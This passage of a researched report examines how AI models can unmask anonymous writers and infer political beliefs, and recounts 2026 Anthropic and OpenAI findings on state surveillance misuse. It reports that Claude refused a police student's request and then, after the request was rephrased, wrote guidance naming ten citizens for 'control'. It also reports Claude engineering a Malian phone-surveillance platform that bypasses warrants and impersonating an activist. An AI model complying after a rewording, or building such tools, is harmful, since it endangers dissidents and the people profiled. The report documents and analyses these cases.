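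The largest group of texts was anonymous reviews from 2020 of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One of the study's authors had helped to run the conference and had the reviewers' names. The table gives the share of texts for which three of the models named the right author.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
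|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous ICML reviews from 2020 | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 22.3% |
| Other private reviews, by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 9.3% |
| New research papers (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| New stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 22.8% |
| New Reddit comments (username only) | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 5.2% |
| New reviews published by journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 13.0% |

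The theory from Piper's reader can't explain the results on the conference reviews, since 3,342 different people wrote them and few can be known for playing guessing games with Claude. The reviewers wrote them six years earlier and had good reason to expect anonymity. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5, yet Fable did better on every kind of text and named nearly twice as many authors on Reddit.

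A list of possible writers also helps. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The maximum possible was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. A government trying to find out who wrote an anonymous leak from one ministry would have a similar list in that ministry's staff directory.

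In the Reddit test, the models named only a username, which identifies a real person only if someone can connect the account to its owner. Fable 5.2 was much more accurate for people who posted often. It correctly named the writer of 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, compared with 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for those with none. Overall, it identified 26% of the users at least once. The comments all had at least 200 words, which is long for Reddit.

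Whether a model can identify a writer seems to depend mostly on how familiar it already is with that person. Desai and colleagues gave the models only a name or username and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 failed on all 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. For now, this method therefore poses little risk to dissidents who have published nothing under their own names or a regular pseudonym, but much more to journalists and academics who write anonymously.

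The models identified somewhat more authors when given more time to reason. Among Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, it identified 8% correctly at its lowest reasoning setting and 38% at its highest. The group had only 19 accounts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Fable 5.2's confidence scores were also fairly reliable. On the recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was 25% or more. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers. But at that rate, a search through a million texts would confidently name the wrong person about 3,000 times.

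Running the model again can expose some of these mistakes. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of about 30% of the Reddit comments in each of five runs, but it gave the same answer every time for only a third of the comments. When its answer changed, it usually went from one wrong name to another. An official who ran the model once would see a single name and wouldn't know whether another run would give a different one.

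### Style or subject

A text contains its author's interests, knowledge and experiences as well as their style, so these results don't show that everyone has a unique style. Reviewers, for example, often recommend their own work. For the published journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of the others.

Desai and colleagues tried to measure how well a model could identify a paper's authors from its subject alone. They used 34 new research papers that a detector had classified as written by people. Given five keywords about a paper and asked for two researchers who worked on the problem, Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time. When it read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it answered correctly for 76% of the papers.

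The difference between 53% and 76% can't be attributed to style alone, because the full text also contains more research details and citations, and the model was answering a different question. The experiment does show that a specialist's topic can be enough to identify them, even if someone else rewrites every sentence.

The Finnish researcher Järviniemi reports a similar result in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*. He gave the model a few sentences of his writing, including two short messages to friends translated from Finnish, and it named him about half the time. Translation removes much of a writer's choice of words, but one message mentioned a list of about 20 Finns and both were about this kind of experiment, which must have greatly reduced the number of plausible authors.

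The clearest evidence that style matters comes from a test in which Desai and colleagues had another model disguise the style of their texts while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had each identified who wrote about 41% of the private reviews, and this dropped to about 15% after the rewriting. On research papers, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. A reviewer's comments can apply to many papers in a field, so the wording may be one of the few things that set the reviewer apart. A rewritten paper still describes the same work, which perhaps only one group is doing.

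## Whether an old record shows what a person believed

An official can link an old post to the right person, understand every word of it and still be wrong about what that person believed. They may have been joking, trying to please friends or staying out of trouble. Even if they meant what they wrote, they may have changed their mind since.

### How long opinions last

The best evidence comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions more than once. The political scientist Philip Converse used one that followed Americans from 1956 to 1960, and reported in a 1964 essay that their party loyalty was much steadier than their views on policy. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

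Converse thought that many people had no real opinion on these questions and answered more or less at random. Later researchers attributed more of the inconsistency to the questions themselves. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions about the same issue, and found that the averages could be nearly as stable as party loyalty. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey concluded in 2020 that most people's answers vary around a settled position and seldom change permanently. Same-sex marriage is an exception, because many Americans changed their minds about it and didn't change back.

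A ten-year-old post is about as informative as a recent one if a person's opinion only fluctuates around a stable view, though neither is strong evidence by itself. Older posts are worse evidence if people change their minds for good. Suppose 1% of the people on each side of a question switch sides every year. After ten years, about 91% are on the side where they started, including a few who have switched twice. If 3% switch every year, the figure is about 77%.

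An American's party ten years ago is therefore a fairly good guide to their party now, but a single post about a policy is a much poorer guide to their present view of it. Age matters too. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin found in 1989 that people's political attitudes change most in their late teens and early twenties, when many people write a lot online. Most of this research comes from democracies with long-established parties, so it may not apply where the parties, or the whole system of government, have changed.

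### When tweets and survey answers disagree

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared tweets by 1,129 Americans with the same people's survey answers from 2020 and early 2021. Five of the researchers read the tweets and judged whether each writer was for or against Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns or Covid vaccines.

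Excluding people who gave neutral survey answers, about 25% of those whose tweets looked anti-Trump said in the survey that they supported him. About 30% of those whose tweets looked favourable to masks or vaccines gave the opposite answer in the survey. Tweets that looked pro-Trump, anti-mask or anti-vaccine matched the person's survey answer more than 90% of the time.

These figures depend on how the researchers chose the tweets. They took similar numbers of people from each side, although 66% of the survey's respondents favoured masks and 15% opposed them. With the real proportions, the error rate for apparent supporters of masks would fall from 30% to roughly 10%. For apparent opponents, it could rise from 10% to about a third, because there are fewer real opponents.

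Some mismatches came from people changing their minds. Several people who had been reluctant to get vaccinated later tweeted about getting the injection. Tweets and survey answers also agreed less often as the time between them grew. However, two survey answers from the same person matched more often than a tweet and a survey answer did, whatever the gap, so time can't explain all the mismatches. The mismatches leaned liberal, as Twitter did, and some conservatives may have kept quiet or posted what their followers wanted to read.

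The readers also almost never recognised neutral people. Joseph and colleagues suspect that people tend to tweet about an issue only once they have made up their minds. If so, a person's old posts will show very little of the doubt they felt before reaching a conclusion.

### Words, symbols and brands that became political later

The meaning of a post can change even if its author never edits it. Pepe the Frog was a character in a 2005 comic. In 2016 the Anti-Defamation League, a group that fights antisemitism, added the frog to its list of hate symbols, while stressing that most uses were innocent. Praise for Tesla in 2014 would have suggested an interest in the environment, but a reader who remembers Elon Musk campaigning for Trump in 2024 may interpret it differently.

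The political side associated with an opinion can also change. In 2008 Barack Obama said that he opposed same-sex marriage, so a post from that year taking the same position is weak evidence of its author's party. In Turkey, the government and the Gülen movement fell out only in 2013, so someone who praised the movement's schools in 2010 could easily have been a government supporter. Sometimes the change takes only months. Joseph and colleagues mention a person who retweeted a pro-mask message from the Florida senator Rick Scott early in the pandemic. A retweet of Scott could have meant something different later that year, after he began mixing pro-mask and anti-mask messages.

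Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for everyday English words that have become insults. They checked more than 20,000 candidates against American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024, and found 19, including "snowflake" and "karen". These words still have their old meanings, so a post about snowflakes from 2005 is probably about the weather, as are many from last winter.

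Franzese and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they always were. They base this warning on other research and didn't test it directly, but they did find that models are unreliable at identifying such changes. They asked two of Google's Gemini 3 models to judge 522 words, once as a linguist of the early twentieth century and once as a modern one. Between runs of the same model, the lists of words judged to have changed overlapped by only about 20% on average.

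### Tests on older text

The clearest political test used GPT-2, a small and long-outdated language model. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained it on labelled tweets by American politicians from one year, then tested how well it predicted the politician's party from single tweets from the same year or a different one. The table gives its F1 scores. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

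| Year of the training tweets | Score on tweets from 2015 | Score on tweets from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.914 | 0.484 |
| 2020 | 0.458 | 0.780 |

A model trained on tweets from 2020 did no better than guessing on tweets from 2015. One reason is that Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true in 2020, so the model had learned to predict Democrats more often. The change of president probably mattered too, since a politician who attacked the president was most likely a Republican in 2015 and a Democrat in 2020. Giving the model unlabelled tweets from 2015 barely helped, raising the score from 0.458 to 0.472.

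Some classifiers' performance declines less over time. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) reports that performance at predicting a user's party fell by at most 9% on people who had tweeted only after the period used for training. However, the test did not cover posts written before that period, which an investigator of old posts would need to classify.

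Today's models should do better than GPT-2 did. They were trained on text from many years and, given a post's date, can infer who was president. Sucu and colleagues tested models on forum posts from before 2006, and the models did only moderately well. The study had no newer posts for comparison, so it can't show whether the posts' age was the reason.

A study of weather records offers some evidence that current models still judge the past by the present. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) had six recent models read 702 passages about the weather, mostly in German and dating from 1500 to 2000, and rate how warm or cold each month had been on a scale from −3 to +3. Compared with climate historians' ratings, those of all six models drifted warmer as the passages became more recent, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Removing years and calendar terms from the text hardly changed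 this drift in the four models retested.

Creanga and Dinu think the models were applying a present-day belief that the world has warmed. Their explanation is plausible but not certain, since old spelling still shows roughly when someone wrote a passage. The effect was small, accounting for at most about 5% of the variation in the models' errors.

Other researchers have studied whether models can write like people in the past. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that further training produced imitations good enough to fool an automated judge but not human readers. The *Chronologic* benchmark (2026) tests whether models can answer as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s would have. Imitating a writer from the past is a different skill from understanding one, so a poor imitation doesn't prove that a model would misread an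 old post.

None of these studies compared how accurately a current model interprets political posts of different ages. To do that, researchers would need posts from several years by people who had stated their politics at the time.

### Estimating answers that people never gave

Survey researchers have had more success at recovering past opinions. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans for their opinions since 1972 but leaves out many questions each year. They tried to estimate how people interviewed in one year would have answered a question asked only in other years, which they call retrodiction.

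The model represents each question, person and year as a list of numbers. A language model produces the numbers for each question from its wording, while those for people and years come from the survey data, which cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions. The model then learns how the three interact. For instance, it can use someone's answers about religion and abortion to help estimate what that person would have said about same-sex marriage.

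To test the method, Kim and Lee hid all the answers to a question from certain years and tried to recover them. A revised version of the paper reports an AUC of 0.862, similar to the Facebook study's score for party. When the hidden year was earlier than any year with answers to that question in the training data, the model got about 76% of individual answers right. The AUC fell to 0.701 for questions with no answers in the training data. The model was better at predicting strong partisans than independents. Kim and Lee say such predictions should not be the direct basis for decisions that put individuals at risk.

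Later researchers have built "digital twins", models that answer new questions as a particular person would. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small OpenAI model given a person's answers to a long survey predicted other answers exactly right 56% to 57% of the time. This rose to 62% to 63% when the researchers gave it a selection of the relevant answers. Another team's twins, in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), scored 0.83 to 0.86 on questions from the General Social Survey, compared with 0.74 for a model given only demographic details.

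The team calculated those last scores by dividing the twin's accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, a score of 0.85 would mean the twin was right 68% of the time.

Survey researchers who use retrodiction have much better material than an official working from old posts. Their respondents answered standard questions with little reason to fear the consequences, whereas people choose what to post and who will see it, and they leave out a great deal. The General Social Survey also mostly interviews different people each time, so the model estimates what a person interviewed in 1990 would have said in 1990 from their other answers in the same interview. It doesn't infer what someone believed in 1990 from what they say today.

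### What people hide

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. It goes further than keeping quiet, because people may praise a government they privately dislike. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People who hid their opposition couldn't tell how many others were doing the same. Once some protested openly, joining them was safer for the next person.

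Preference falsification, in which people publicly express views they don't hold, makes loyal posts almost useless as evidence of belief. Suppose that 70% of a population support the government and 30% oppose it, and that 90% of supporters post congratulations on the leader's birthday. If 80% of opponents also do so out of fear, about 72% of the people who post congratulations are supporters, barely more than the 70% in the whole population. If nobody is afraid and only 10% of opponents post congratulations, about 95% of the people who post them are supporters.

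Fear also affects the AI systems that governments train on their citizens' posts. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an experiment by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese company used to find politically sensitive content. Because people had learned not to write certain things, the model had few examples of what it was supposed to find. Adding more Weibo posts made almost no difference, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved its accuracy considerably.

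Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) argue more broadly that censorship and propaganda make a country's data more uniform, and that repressive governments can compensate with data from democracies.

The experiment was about censoring posts, not judging their writers' loyalty. Self-censorship is also stronger in some authoritarian countries than in others, so the result may not apply everywhere. Large language models have already learned from text written in freer countries, which gives a government some of the benefit that Yang got by adding Twitter data. But the models may also have picked up official views. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that state-controlled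 media can shape what they write. Even with perfect training data, a model can't read opinions that people never wrote down.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that better engineering can't eliminate errors. A government has to decide how suspicious someone must look before it acts. If it sets this threshold low, it punishes many innocent people and risks a backlash, but a high threshold misses real opponents. People also adapt by using coded language and moving to private chats. Anastasopoulos and Lian predict "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its controls, meets resistance and abruptly loosens them again.

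Any imperfect test has this trade-off, but the backlash is less certain. The essay's main example is China, which suddenly retreated from its "zero Covid" policy after protests in November 2022 against lockdowns that affected almost everyone. A government that wrongly accuses members of an unpopular minority may face much less resistance. Turkey removed wrongly listed people from its ByLock list and kept prosecuting the rest.

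### Posts from before a crackdown

Concealment is less of a problem with old records. People who posted before a crackdown had less reason to hide what they thought, and they can't go back and make their posts more careful. The lawyer in Crimea shared his video when the organisation in it was legal. In the birthday example, a government that reads posts from a freer period is closer to the 95% case than to the 72% case. It can also learn from those posts how its critics used to write, which was the information missing from Yang's Weibo data.

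This is probably the strongest reason for a government to use old records instead of what people write now. It makes the argument about authoritarian data weaker for countries that became repressive recently, such as Russia or Turkey, than for China, where censorship is older than Weibo.

Even records from a freer period may not show what a person believed. Cautious people may have kept quiet then because they saw trouble coming or worried about their employers. Many people also delete old posts when a crackdown begins, as some in Hong Kong did before the national security law of 2020. Unless the government has an earlier copy, it will mainly find posts by people who forgot about them or thought they had nothing to fear, and those people may not be its most committed opponents.

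The posts also don't show what happened after they were written. A crackdown can turn supporters into opponents, and it can frighten or persuade opponents into giving up politics. A model that learned to recognise dissent from old posts may miss the coded language people now use instead. People whose old posts were more candid are more likely to have since stopped talking that way, and the government can't easily tell whether they have changed their minds or only their behaviour.

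### How the errors multiply

An official who infers that someone held a certain view at a certain time has to get the person, the view and the date right. Suppose the official gets the person right 90% of the time, the view 80% and the date 90%, and that the errors are independent. The official then gets all three right about 65% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9).

Out of 1,000 such conclusions, 100 concern the wrong person, 180 have the right person but the wrong view, and 72 have the right person and view but the wrong date. The remaining 648 are entirely correct. If the official also assumes that the person still holds the view, and this is true 80% of the time, the share of correct conclusions drops to about 52%.

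The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a short, vague post may be hard to link, interpret and date, so several mistakes can occur in the same case. The original three steps are all right 80% of the time if the mistakes overlap as much as possible, and 60% if they never overlap, so the 65% figure is nearer the bottom of the range.

Reading more posts could raise the accuracy of the inferred view from 80% to 99%, but overall accuracy would then be only about 80%, because extra posts don't help if the account belongs to someone else. The link between account and person may also be less reliable for older records. Lermen and colleagues could often match accounts across a one-year gap, but models failed to recognise a blogger's drafts from 2003.

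The calculation also assumes that 80% of the views the official attributes to people are correct, whoever the official is looking for. In the earlier example of a search for rare dissidents, only 8% were correct. With that figure, about 7% of the conclusions would be entirely correct.

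## 2025 to 2026: state surveillance found by AI companies

Researchers ran nearly all the tests of language models described so far, and the results put nobody in danger. Governments that look for dissidents don't publish their own tests, so since 2025 some of the best evidence of how they use these models has come from AI companies, which can search their customers' conversations for abuse. The companies have found police users, contractors and an exiled opposition group sorting people by their politics. They haven't established how often the sorting was right, and they seldom know what happened to the people sorted.

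### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes accounts the company banned for misusing its Claude models. The surveillance cases date from January to July 2026, and none involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models.

Anthropic could see what these users typed or uploaded and how Claude replied, but usually not what they did with the answers. It worked out who they were from technical traces, public sources and the conversations themselves. One user in China, for instance, said they were an information security officer for the state. Such claims may be false, and Anthropic gives a confidence level for only some of its conclusions.

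| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks was behind it | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf | The vendor S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, or someone acting for it | None given |
| Iranian case files and analysis of tweets | Two units associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies | High |
| Ten Chinese citizens listed for "control" | A police academy student with links to a municipal cyber police unit | None given |
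| Recruiting informants on Uyghur units in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
| Daily briefings on Chinese dissidents | A contractor with Chinese government clients | Medium |
| Files on religious leaders across Asia | An intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government | None given |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | A consultant working with the state intelligence service | None given |
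| Profiles of people inside Iran | People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | None given |

The low rating for the operation in Syria reflects doubt about whether the user was a contractor or a state security officer. Anthropic expresses no doubt that the operation served the Chinese government.

### A vendor's pilot

The case most like the Reddit research was a commercial product. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and around the Persian Gulf. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each poster's location, political leaning and demographic group, with a confidence rating for every finding. The six groups, which overlapped, were urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. The platform also divided people in the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government. It then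 produced briefings in formal Arabic that looked like government reports, so the intended customers were probably in the Gulf states.

Anthropic doesn't say how many posts the platform had from each person. If it often had only one, the political labels were probably poor, as GPT-4o's were for single texts by American partisans. A newer model might do better, but to find out, someone would have to test its labels and confidence ratings on Persian posts by people whose politics were known. Anthropic mentions no such test.

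The platform closely resembled one in a brochure from S2T, a company Anthropic describes as apparently Israeli-Singaporean. The journalism network Forbidden Stories wrote about the brochure in 2023 after finding it in leaked Colombian military files. According to Forbidden Stories, S2T also offered to infiltrate private chat groups with fake accounts and break into people's devices. Anthropic couldn't confirm this, and found no evidence that anyone had used these later stages against real targets before it banned the account.

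Anthropic found more than 255 invented social media accounts, which it thought were being kept for later use. But in its list of technical indicators, it describes such account names as part of a "synthetic training corpus", so some of them may have been test data. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage, and its report doesn't show that the platform had harmed anyone yet.

### Case files with a field for beliefs

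Anthropic banned 16 accounts that belonged to two Iranian units. One, an organisation with seven departments and offices across the country, claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in Qom, used Claude to build tools to identify the people behind online accounts. The tools included a browser extension that was presented as a prayer-times tool but collected the identities of social media users.

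Both units put their findings into a shared system called Arman. Each person's file had fields for a national ID number, criminal record, social media accounts and beliefs, along with a tab labelled "action". Few documents show so plainly an authority recording its opinion of people's beliefs alongside what it might do about them. One of the units had Claude build a new web interface from Arman's existing code, so the beliefs field probably predates that unit's use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't report who filled in the field, on what evidence, or whether "beliefs" meant politics, religion or both.

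It is also unclear how the unit identified the 39 accounts. Anthropic describes the work on the tweets as social-network analysis, which examines the connections between accounts and doesn't need a language model, as Conover's retweet study showed. But Anthropic also says a user gave Claude a large volume of posts and asked it to assess opposition sentiment, so the model must have read some of them. At ten seconds a tweet, one person would need about 431 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks, to read all 155,216. Claude saved the unit a lot of labour if it read them all, but the unit learned very little if the 39 were prominent opponents whom any Iranian official could have named.

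(The overview of Anthropic's surveillance chapter mentions "hundreds of thousands" of posts. The case study gives the lower, exact figure.)

The units also vetted candidates for official positions. This is traditional loyalty screening, like the polygraph tests that the US National Research Council criticised, except that the candidates may not know which of their records the units have read. Anthropic does not give the criteria or results of the vetting.

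Anthropic has high confidence that the units were part of Iran's security apparatus. The figure of 6,388 people is the organisation's own claim, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them the organisation profiled with Claude's help. Anthropic also doesn't report what officials entered under "action", or whether anything happened to the owners of the 39 accounts.

### Ten people for "control"

Anthropic banned a cluster of accounts that it connected to "stability maintenance", the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One user, apparently a police academy student, asked Claude for a weekly report on the subject. Claude refused, but after the user rephrased the request, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The guidance sorted them by what the authorities should do: stop them from petitioning, summon them for a coercive talk,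 or closely monitor their movements and communications.

Petitioning is a legal way to complain to higher authorities in China. Someone who petitions about a corrupt local official may have great faith in the national government. The categories in the report don't reflect this, because they describe the trouble a person might cause rather than what the person believes. A system that applies such categories correctly can still treat a loyal citizen as an opponent.

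Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude chose the ten from a longer list or found their names in the material it received. It also doesn't say whether any police officer acted on the guidance. A student might have written it as coursework, although the people in it were apparently real.

The related accounts belonged to working officials. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to help run a system that queried a government surveillance database and sent daily reports to supervisors. A local state security bureau profiled activists abroad, asking for the starting point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers the bureau's case the most serious of the three because it looks like scouting before an operation, though it does not report that one followed.

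The bureau's reports described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces. In the operation against religious leaders, the user told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and call the spiritual movement Falun Gong an "evil cult". In these cases, the user had already supplied the verdict, and Claude wrote it up in the required format without inferring anyone's loyalty, so a more accurate model wouldn't make such a file any fairer.

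### Looking for people whose loyalty was weak

The operation in Syria depended on inference. The user wanted informants on armed Uyghur units, which China regards as terrorist groups, that had joined the new Syrian army. Claude used material from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to profile people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The user also picked out those with relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic notes that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

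The aim here was to find doubt, which is especially difficult to infer from posts. In the study by Joseph and colleagues, readers almost never recognised people who were neutral, even though those people had no military unit to hide their doubts from. But a recruiter can tolerate many wrong guesses, because most result only in an unanswered message. The consequences may be worse for the people who receive the messages, if their comrades find out and suspect them.

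In this operation, the user contacted real people and offered some of them payment for information. The user knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone accepted. It suspects the user meant to give the results to a case officer.

### Phone records in Mali

Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, so it works even on people who post nothing. An officer can enter any phone number and get a written dossier on the person who uses it. Anthropic believes that one consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, built the system with Claude doing most of the engineering.

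Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around that requirement. The consultant also had the warrant check removed from the part that writes the dossiers, and set the platform to keep records indefinitely. If the platform still works in 2036, an officer will be able to look up whom a new opposition leader was calling in 2026, before anyone had a reason to watch that person.

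The platform can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, match people to the national biometric register and flag anyone who uses encryption or a VPN. The flagging resembles the Xinjiang police's list of suspicious apps and has the same weakness, since plenty of people use VPNs for work or to watch films. The platform also infers secret meetings. Anthropic doesn't explain how, but if the platform looks for phones that are often in the same place, it will also pick up colleagues, neighbours and couples.

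According to Anthropic's overview, Claude designed the software but didn't analyse people's records, although a sentence in the case study reads as though Claude wrote the dossiers itself. The finished platform runs a different language model on the agency's own computers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and activists. Anthropic cites this as background but doesn't connect any particular detention to Lakana 360. There is no public count of the dossiers officers have requested.

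### An opposition group's own profiles

Opposition groups can sort people this way too. Anthropic linked an operation that profiled people inside Iran to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic, and to its political front. The operation collected material from over 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to decide which propaganda to send them. It also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of individuals.

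Arrest history is an ambiguous clue to whether someone supports the MEK, because Iranians who protest against their government may also dislike the group. An arrest may suggest a potential supporter to the MEK and an enemy to the Iranian police, but neither should treat it as a sign of support for the MEK.

The operation also had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they weren't talking to the activist. Stylometry becomes less reliable if a model can copy a person's style this well. Anyone who later obtains those conversations may attribute to the activist opinions the activist never expressed, though the contacts' replies were probably sincere.

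At least four of the people involved worked for the media outlets of the MEK's political front. A committee approved material, which suggests that leaders directed the work, but Anthropic couldn't verify how much control they had. Anthropic reports no arrests or other harm inside Iran as a result. Still, a list of Iranians with their political alignment and arrest history would endanger everyone on it if the security services obtained it.

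### OpenAI and the "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's most detailed case concerns how the authorities treated critics they had already identified. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused the user's request for help with a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The user also used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations".

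According to those progress reports, the operations involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models run on local computers. The staff filed false complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forged documents and impersonated US officials to intimidate critics. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes the campaign as a mixture of online manipulation and offline coercion, aimed at people in China and abroad.

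OpenAI searched the internet and found activity that matched some of these tactics, including some aimed at dissidents outside China. The evidence for the campaign's size is weaker because it comes from the user's own documents, and officials who write progress reports have a reason to make their work look extensive. The documents also suggested that the campaign against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT despite the refusal.

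OpenAI had been publishing cases for two years by then. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The total includes scams and hacking as well as authoritarian governments' attempts to control their populations, so it isn't a count of surveillance cases. Nimmo concluded that the users behind these networks "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities.

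### The Citizen Lab's reading

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has studied digital threats to activists for over two decades. In October 2026, the website Just Security published *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, in which three Citizen Lab researchers, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, argue that Anthropic's cases reveal four changes. anoni.net's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises them.

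AI lowers the cost of surveillance because it can do some of the work of linguists, intelligence analysts and software engineers. It can also assemble information that exile communities have scattered across social media, messaging apps and public databases, which officials can then use to map people's contacts, infer their politics and locate them. Agencies now build models into fixed routines that a few staff can supervise. The results can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants.

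Evidence for the fourth change is the thinnest. Pundyk and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's cases don't show that any of this research led to a physical attack, that one company saw these cases over a short period, and that some of the attributions are uncertain. They still regard the cases as unusually detailed evidence because earlier warnings had mostly extrapolated from what the technology could do.

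People may be harmed even when no attack on them is known. In the group's earlier interviews, people whom governments had threatened online described fear and isolation, and some censored themselves or gave up activism. Researchers have no easy way to find the people in Anthropic's cases. Google and Apple warn their users about attacks by governments, but a person whom an official profiles with Claude may never have used it. Pundyk and colleagues therefore want AI companies to warn whole communities, in languages their members understand. As of 8 November 2026, anoni.net had found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

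Repression across borders was common before officials had these tools. In *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025), Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political freedom, found that 48 governments physically targeted people in 103 countries between 2014 and 2024. The number of incidents has risen every year since Freedom House began publishing its data in 2021. Most of that period came before governments could use capable language models, so AI can't be the main explanation for the rise, but it may contribute from now on.

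### Whether AI replaces analysts

Anthropic says that a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Axios repeated this in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Anthropic's account is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that AI has replaced analysts.

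The case study supports a more modest claim, that one operator ran four streams of work and used Claude in place of a team of analysts. It gives no figures for the unit's earlier staff or output, and doesn't explain how Anthropic knows about either. The teams may have lost their jobs to Claude, moved to other work or never existed on the scale the user implied.

If "thousands" means 3,000 a month, one operator working 22 eight-hour days would have about three and a half minutes for each investigation. That is enough time to check the formatting, but not to check whether Claude has confused two people with the same name or taken a joke seriously. If a unit works this way, errors that an analyst might have caught will go into the files.

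Other cases give the claim mixed support. The recruiter in Syria could do without an Arabic speaker, and the consultant in Mali could do without a team of engineers. But the contractor who wrote daily briefings on Chinese dissidents processed between 15 and somewhat over 30 news articles a day, few enough for one person to read. The state security bureau that profiled activists abroad wrote a manual on using AI, which suggests that it still had staff to train. The "cyber special operations" that OpenAI described involved at least hundreds of people. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Ben Nimmo calling them "resource intensive".

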